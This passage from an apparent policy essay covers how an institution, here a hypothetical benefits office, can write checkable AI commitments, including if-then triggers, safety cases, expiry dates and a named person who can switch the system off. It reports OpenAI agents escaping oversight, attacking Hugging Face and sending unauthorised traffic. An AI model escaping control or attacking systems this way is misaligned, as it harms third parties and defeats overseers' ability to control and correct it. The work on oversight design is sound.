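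For now, the most serious outside check is ordinary law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under its consumer protection and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour and alleged* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents.

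No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the company's new system for reporting misbehaviour by its models (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI had introduced that system in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on concerning behaviour.

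The lawsuit weakens Rost's finding that nobody can impose consequences on a developer that breaks its commitments. If California wins, breaking a voluntary safety promise could become legally risky, even without an AI law. But a company can reduce that risk by promising less, for example "appropriate" instead of "constant" oversight.

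## How can a commitment be written to cover abilities that do not yet exist?

A promise of "appropriate" oversight is hard to break, but the public learns almost nothing from it. Anyone can check the benefits office's list of abilities and tested risks, but a new version of the model can immediately make that list false.

The office needs to word the commitment so that it covers abilities nobody has thought of, while still letting an outsider show that the office has broken it. Several drafting devices help, and they work best together.

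### Approving uses instead of listing risks

The office can list what staff may use the assistant for, since it can't list everything the assistant might be able to do. Suppose its policy allows caseworkers to sort claims, summarise case files and draft letters with the assistant, and requires approval for anything else. If a new version can guess from a letter that the writer is ill, a caseworker who asks for such a guess without approval is breaking the policy, even if the office never foresaw that ability.

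But an unplanned ability can appear within an approved use. For example, a caseworker asks for an approved type of summary, and the model adds that the claimant "seems depressed". The office could approve only summaries of facts recorded in the file, with page numbers, but it won't foresee every case like this. The list of approved uses also restricts only people, not AI agents. OpenAI never approved an attack on Hugging Face, but its agents carried one out.

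### If-then commitments

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use a different approach, the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further training until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop this approach, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The model meets the trigger if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's parameters where terrorists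 are very unlikely to reach them.

People who disagree about whether or when an ability will arrive can still agree on a commitment like this. Those who expect it next year get protection in time, and those who think it will never arrive give up little beyond the effort of testing.

Testing for the trigger is difficult, though. The ideal experiment would have novices try to make a weapon, which nobody can allow, so testers usually set easier tasks such as biology questions. If a model fails the easy task, it probably can't do the hard one. But frontier models now answer such questions better than people with PhDs, so testers can no longer infer much from a pass. Karnofsky suggests a safety buffer, which means acting when tests show that the ability is fairly near.

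The greater weakness is that somebody has to think of the dangerous ability before a commitment can name it. Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. His partial answer is that many dangers call for the same protections, so storing a model's parameters securely will probably help against threats nobody has foreseen. He also thinks these commitments suit sudden disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. If the assistant's letters discourage a few more people from appealing each month, the office may never reach a point that triggers the commitment.

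A developer can also argue that it hasn't quite reached the trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause. Triggers are easy to choose with hindsight, and no company had signed these. But the example shows that a phrase like "what looks like" leaves a lot of room for argument once stopping has become expensive.

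Karnofsky would let early voluntary commitments include an escape clause that allows a developer to stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. The clause makes a commitment easier to sign, but it is most likely to apply when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's 2026 revision has a similar problem.

The benefits office could write its own if-then commitment. If the assistant completes more than 90 percent of test claims from start to finish without a serious mistake, the claims system must refuse any decision that a caseworker hasn't entered herself. At that level of accuracy, busy staff will be tempted to let the assistant decide. But this protection is so cheap that the office should have it from the start. A trigger is more useful when the protection is too expensive to put in place before anyone needs it.

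### Reviewing the system whenever it changes

The office may not know when the assistant gains an ability, but it usually knows when it has changed the model, connected a new tool or given access to more people. It can promise a new review after each of these changes without predicting what the review will find.

A developer can write a similar rule that leaves room for small changes. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety assessment that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for further training equal to about a tenth of the original computation. Once the model has used up those allowances, the developer has to prepare a new assessment.

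But computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, because a little fine-tuning can disable a safeguard. The office should therefore sort changes by what they affect. A new version that only drafts letters needs a review of its letters, while connecting a model to the payments system requires a full review even if the model is the same.

Relins and Birks are right that the office can't simply transfer its approval from one version of a model to its successors. But they go too far in arguing that the approval provides no evidence about those successors, since the old test results are still relevant.

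This device misses changes that the supplier doesn't announce and changes in how people work. A caseworker may discover in March that the assistant will estimate who is likely to appeal, even though the office has changed nothing since January.

### Promising a measured rate

An office that uses an AI assistant to write letters can report how many errors it finds and commit to a limit. For example, it can say that it found a wrong deadline in 4 of the 2,000 letters it checked last quarter, and that it will stop using the assistant for letters if the number passes 10. A single mistake would make the claim "Our letters give the correct deadline" false, but the office can report some errors and still keep this commitment. The commitment also still applies when the model changes, because it concerns the letters and not the software that wrote them.

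One group's rate can be much higher than the average, so the office also has to publish the rate for each large group of claimants. The office can count only the kinds of mistake that somebody has defined.

Rates also don't work for rare disasters. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the 3/n bound, a developer would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to support a claim of lower risk by counting. The developer instead has to argue that such an event is unlikely, and other people have to judge whether the argument is good.

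### Expiry dates and a person who can stop the system

An expiry date makes the office review the assistant again even if nothing seems to have changed, because its approval ends on a set day unless somebody renews it. If an unplanned ability appears at a random time during a twelve-month approval, the next review will be six months away on average. With a six-month approval, the average is three months.

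Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, recommend expiry dates for AI agents because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs. They propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and a date on which it stops. They cite a survey in which 82 percent of organisations found unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring old ones. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its figures as rough.

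Renewal can easily become a formality if the form needs only a signature, so the office should also require test results from the previous three months.

The last way to cover future abilities is to give a named person the power to switch the system off. She can act without a rule that describes the problem in advance, so this covers unforeseen abilities better than any list. Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to prove the power is real by using it or testing it while an outsider watches. The benefits office could switch the assistant off for one morning every three months, record how long it takes to shut down, and have caseworkers write the letters themselves.

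But she has to recognise that something is wrong. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. She also can't undo everything. If the assistant sends 50 letters an hour and the office takes two and a half hours to act, as OpenAI did in September, 125 letters will already be in the post.

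### Broad principles or precise rules?

Most of these devices are rules, and rules have well-known disadvantages when technology is changing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit of 70 miles per hour with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. Police can enforce the limit with a camera, but 70 is too fast in fog. The instruction covers fog and vehicles not yet invented, but drivers and police will disagree about what "reasonable" means. Companies can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road.

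Schuett and colleagues recommend deciding separately how precise each requirement should be. A precise rule makes sense when people understand the risk, know what behaviour reduces it, and need certainty about what is allowed. By this test, the office should have a precise rule about appeal deadlines, because it knows what happens when a deadline is wrong and that copying the date from its own database prevents most of these mistakes. It can't write a precise rule about everything the next version of the assistant might infer from a letter, so for that it needs a principle, such as "the assistant must not put a claimant at a disadvantage that she can't see or challenge".

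"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments begin mostly with principles, supervise developers closely, build up regulators' expertise quickly, and add more rules as knowledge improves. This advice assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety measures but have the wrong incentives, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If those assumptions are wrong, the paper accepts that more rules might be better from the start. Regulators can also move from rules to principles, as the American nuclear regulator began to do in the 1990s because its detailed requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island.

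An institution that writes its own commitments should be more cautious than a government about relying on principles. Schuett and colleagues pair principles with an outside supervisor, but the benefits office would write the principle, interpret it and judge its own compliance. Google was in the same position with the word "appropriate". Unless the office can find an outsider to judge its compliance, it should use precise rules wherever it knows enough to write them.

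### How a safety case joins the two

A safety case lets an institution keep a broad principle and still give outsiders something to check. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method formally in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. For the office's letters, they might look like this:

- **Scope:** the version of the model released on 14 September, used by 120 caseworkers to draft letters, with permission to read case files but not change them.
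- **Objective:** claimants lose money or a chance to appeal no more often than they did when caseworkers wrote the letters.
- **Argument:** the database supplies every amount and deadline, a caseworker reads each letter before sending it, and the remaining mistakes are rare enough to meet the objective.
- **Evidence:** a comparison of 2,000 letters by the assistant with 2,000 by caseworkers, results for each large group of claimants, and records showing that the letters match the database.

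The objective is a principle, and the use of the database is a rule. The argument is the reason following the rule should achieve the objective, and most policies leave it out. Suppose a new version fills in the template correctly but adds a closing paragraph with a different deadline. The office has still followed its rule, because the database supplied the official date. But the argument no longer holds, so the office has to fix the letters or stop sending them.

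Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer by treating a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. An unplanned ability therefore doesn't need its own rule, because the system's approval no longer holds if the ability undermines that argument.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that most proposals for frontier AI safety cases use the term without enough of the field's method. These proposals concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests, whereas an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. A safety case of that kind can become "paper safety", a document that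 exists to approve a decision already made.

Their criticism creates a difficulty for the benefits office. The supplier trained the model, so the office can't describe careful decisions made during training. If the supplier won't share its safety case, the office has to say so in its argument and rely more on restrictions it controls, such as read-only access.

Keeping the safety case up to date is also hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles for systems that keep changing, including too much evidence from live use and the difficulty of revising arguments automatically when the AI's behaviour changes. A small office would do better with a ten-page case that its manager rereads after every change than with a long one that nobody reads.

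Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who use them consider them effective. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has objected that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead, in remarks that Feakins and colleagues discuss. His objection is reasonable, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. An independent reviewer whose job is to find the weakest step in the argument would reduce this problem.

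### The benefits office's promises, rewritten

The office can now replace its three promises with wording that it could keep and that others could check. "We control what it says" becomes:

| New clause | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Staff may use the assistant to sort claims, summarise case files and draft letters. Any other use needs approval, and we publish every approval." | The published list, and a monthly check of logged requests for unapproved uses |
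| "The assistant cannot change a payment or send a letter." | Attempts to do both from the assistant's account, repeated after every software change |
| "Each month we check 1,000 of its letters, chosen at random. If more than 20 contain a serious mistake, we stop using it for letters until we know why." | The monthly count, a written definition of a serious mistake, and separate figures for large groups of claimants |
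| "If we find that the assistant can do something we have not tested and that could affect your claim, we will block it or test it within 30 days." | A dated log of discoveries and responses, and regular sessions in which staff look for new abilities |

The clause about payments can be absolute because the payments system enforces it. The limit of 20 mistakes allows for chance variation. If the true rate is 1 percent, the office should find about 10 mistakes a month and will almost never find more than 20. If the rate rises to 3 percent, it will find more than 20 in over 90 percent of months.

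The clause about untested abilities is an if-then commitment that doesn't have to name the triggering ability in advance. It works only if people look for such abilities, and a log that is still empty after a year most likely means that nobody looked very hard.

"We know what it draws on" becomes:

| New clause | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We give the assistant only documents on our published list and the parts of your file that the task requires." | Logs of every passage the office supplied |
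| "Its underlying model also learned from a very large amount of text that we have not read. You can read our supplier's summary of it here." | The supplier's current summary, matched to the version in use |
| "We test how often its answers go beyond our documents, and we publish the result." | Test questions, including some that the documents can't answer, to see whether the assistant declines |
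| "We decide your claim only on facts in your file, where you can see and correct them." | An audit that traces each fact in a sample of decisions to a page in the file |

The promise about deciding claims limits how caseworkers may use what the model infers, so it covers a guess about illness and anything the next version can guess. The office has no way to limit what the model has learned or can infer. An audit could still miss a caseworker who read a guess, was influenced by it, and cited other facts.

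"We answer for how it runs" becomes:

| New clause | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We are responsible for every letter and decision, whoever runs the model. If the assistant's mistake made you miss a deadline, we will accept a late appeal." | Legal power to accept late appeals, and a count of the cases |
| "Maeve Brennan, head of claims, can switch the assistant off. In our last test, on 12 October, this took nine minutes." | A dated record of the test, including whether caseworkers could carry on by hand |
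| "We test the assistant again before we change its model, its tools or who can use it." | The exact version in use, and a test report for each change |
| "This approval ends on 30 June 2027. If we have not published new test results by then, we will stop using the assistant." | Results no more than three months old on the day of renewal |

The office can keep its promise to test before every change only if its contract provides dated model versions or advance notice, as the supplier checklist recommends. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the office has to switch the assistant off until testing is finished.

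The old promises totaled seventeen words, and few claimants will read all twelve new clauses. The office could keep the old promises as headings, as long as the new clauses appear directly underneath and the headings don't overstate the commitments in them.

### How often can an institution re-test?

The promise to test before every change could take a lot of staff time. Epoch AI found that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that a model stayed in the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Suppose a full test of the assistant takes the office six weeks. If the office switches to every new leader, it will spend six of every seven weeks testing, or about 45 weeks a year. If the work occupies three caseworkers, it will use about 134 weeks of their combined time each year.

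Some leading models would lose their place at the top before the office had finished testing them. If each test took nine weeks, the office would finish testing 5.8 models a year but face about 7.4 new ones, so its backlog would keep growing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this kind of backlog "review debt". They want frontier developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it, and to say in advance what checks they must complete before the next step. A growing gap between the two times would be a useful warning, although a slow review isn't necessarily a good one.

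A benefits office doesn't need the best model. Epoch AI's count also covers the whole industry, so a customer that stays with one supplier would have to follow only some of those changes. The office has at least two cheaper choices.

The office can keep one dated version of the model for a year and test it once, but claimants then wait longer for improvements. Suppose a version released halfway through the year would cut the share of letters with serious mistakes from 2 to 1.5 percent. If the office sends 100,000 letters a year, waiting six months to switch would mean about 250 more letters with serious mistakes. The supplier may also retire the old version before the year is over.

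Or it can let specific events trigger a review. It might spend three working days on a short check of each new model, then do a full test only when it has a reason to switch or wants to add a tool. With two full tests a year, the checks and tests together take about 16 weeks.

| Policy | Full tests a year | Weeks of testing a year | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every new leading model | About 7 | About 45 | The model loses its lead before the test ends |
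| Hold one version for a year | 1 | 6 | Claimants wait for improvements, or the supplier retires the version |
| Short check of each new model, full test on triggers | 2 | About 16 | The short check misses a new kind of mistake |

The short check consists mostly of old tests, so it is good at finding old mistakes that have returned but bad at finding new abilities. The office could spend one of the three days letting experienced caseworkers try whatever they like with the assistant, since they are the most likely to ask it for something nobody approved.

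For most offices, the best policy is probably to stay on one model version and use short checks to decide when to switch to a newer one. If the supplier discovers a serious security flaw in the old version, the office may have to switch before it has finished testing, and its commitment should say that this can happen.

### Should institutions wait?

Relins and Birks go further than any of these clauses by recommending that official guidance specify which provisions apply to narrow AI and which to general-purpose AI. If a general-purpose model performs any step in a process, even extracting a date from a letter, the stricter general-purpose provisions would cover the whole process. This would prevent the benefits office from relying on its old tool's error rate when it describes the new assistant. It might also require more work than necessary for a simple task whose results the office can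 measure.

They also recommend using a narrow tool wherever an institution can build a suitable one, and recording the reason whenever it can't. The benefits office could do this immediately, because it still has the claims-sorting tool that its assistant replaced, and it needs the assistant only for other work. If it went back to the old tool, its claims sorting couldn't gain new abilities.

Their most demanding recommendation is to pause operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have developed ways to evaluate the technology for particular police tasks and have enough findings to describe how it behaves in them. An independent body would decide when these conditions were met. It would also have the power to approve uses, suspend them and require new tests when a model changes.

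The argument for pausing first is that withdrawing becomes very hard once a police force depends on a system, because by then it has spent the money, changed how its staff work and promised savings to the public. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude after it had been told to stop supports this. A pause also protects people from unforeseen abilities more completely than any other device does.

But the pause has no end date, and Relins and Birks acknowledge that no country has a body quite like the one they want. They also say that each institution has to generate its own evidence under operational conditions, because findings from one setting transfer poorly to another. But an institution can't easily do that while operational use is on hold.

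A parallel trial would solve part of this problem. The benefits office could have the assistant draft letters for 1,000 real claims while caseworkers write their own without seeing the drafts. Reviewers would compare the two sets to measure the assistant's mistakes, and claimants would receive only the caseworkers' letters. The trial wouldn't show whether caseworkers stop checking carefully after six months of using the assistant, so the office would still need to supervise closely when real use began.

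Pausing also has drawbacks. Relins and Birks cite a British government estimate that fully digitising public services would save over £45 billion a year, with AI automation playing a central part. That figure includes a lot of ordinary digitisation, so a pause in using AI would not forfeit all of it. A smaller calculation is more useful. If the assistant saves 20 minutes on each of 60,000 claims a year, a one-year pause would lose 20,000 hours, about the work of twelve caseworkers, and some claimants would wait longer for money they need for rent.

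A ban may not stop staff from using AI either. Relins and Birks note that individual workers, as well as official programmes, are driving AI's spread in public services. Suppose the office has 200 caseworkers and 30 of them keep using a personal chatbot despite a ban. They might paste in claimants' files, and the office would have no logs, no measured error rate and no control over which version they used. An approved assistant would be easier to supervise, although the office would still have to forbid the others. This argument depends heavily on how many staff would ignore a ban, and surveys of use where there is no ban can't establish that number.

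The case for a pause is strongest where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or leave a child in danger, which is why Relins and Birks chose policing. It is weaker for a letter that a caseworker reads before sending and the office can correct afterwards. An institution can reasonably pause one use and continue with another.

### A public decision register

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an institution keep a register of its important decisions about AI, a measure that would work whether the institution waits or goes ahead. The institution would write each entry before acting, recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The outcome would be added later. The public would see a summary, while an independent supervisor would see everything, including the names of people who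 objected.

If the office wanted the assistant to start drafting refusal letters, the entry might record that a test team found 18 serious mistakes in 2,000 letters, and that a caseworker objected because only 60 of those letters were to people who write in a second language. It might also record that the head of claims ordered 300 more tests before approving the change, and that she can stop the drafting in nine minutes but can't recall letters already sent. Three months later, the office would add the number of refusals it had to correct.

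A register like this doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the model will be able to do. It lets outsiders see whether the office looked for problems and how it responded to warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed the proposal mainly for frontier developers, but they want hospitals, banks and ministries to keep such records too. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its success. The group accepts that a register can't stop anything by itself. They present it as a step one organisation can take alone, before contracts and laws give outsiders the power to intervene.

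Putting names on decisions can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The head of claims might reject a useful tool because her name would appear on an approval that went wrong but not on a delay that left people waiting. The office can correct for this by recording decisions not to act. If she delays the tool another year, the register should include her reasons and her estimate of how much longer claimants will wait for their money.
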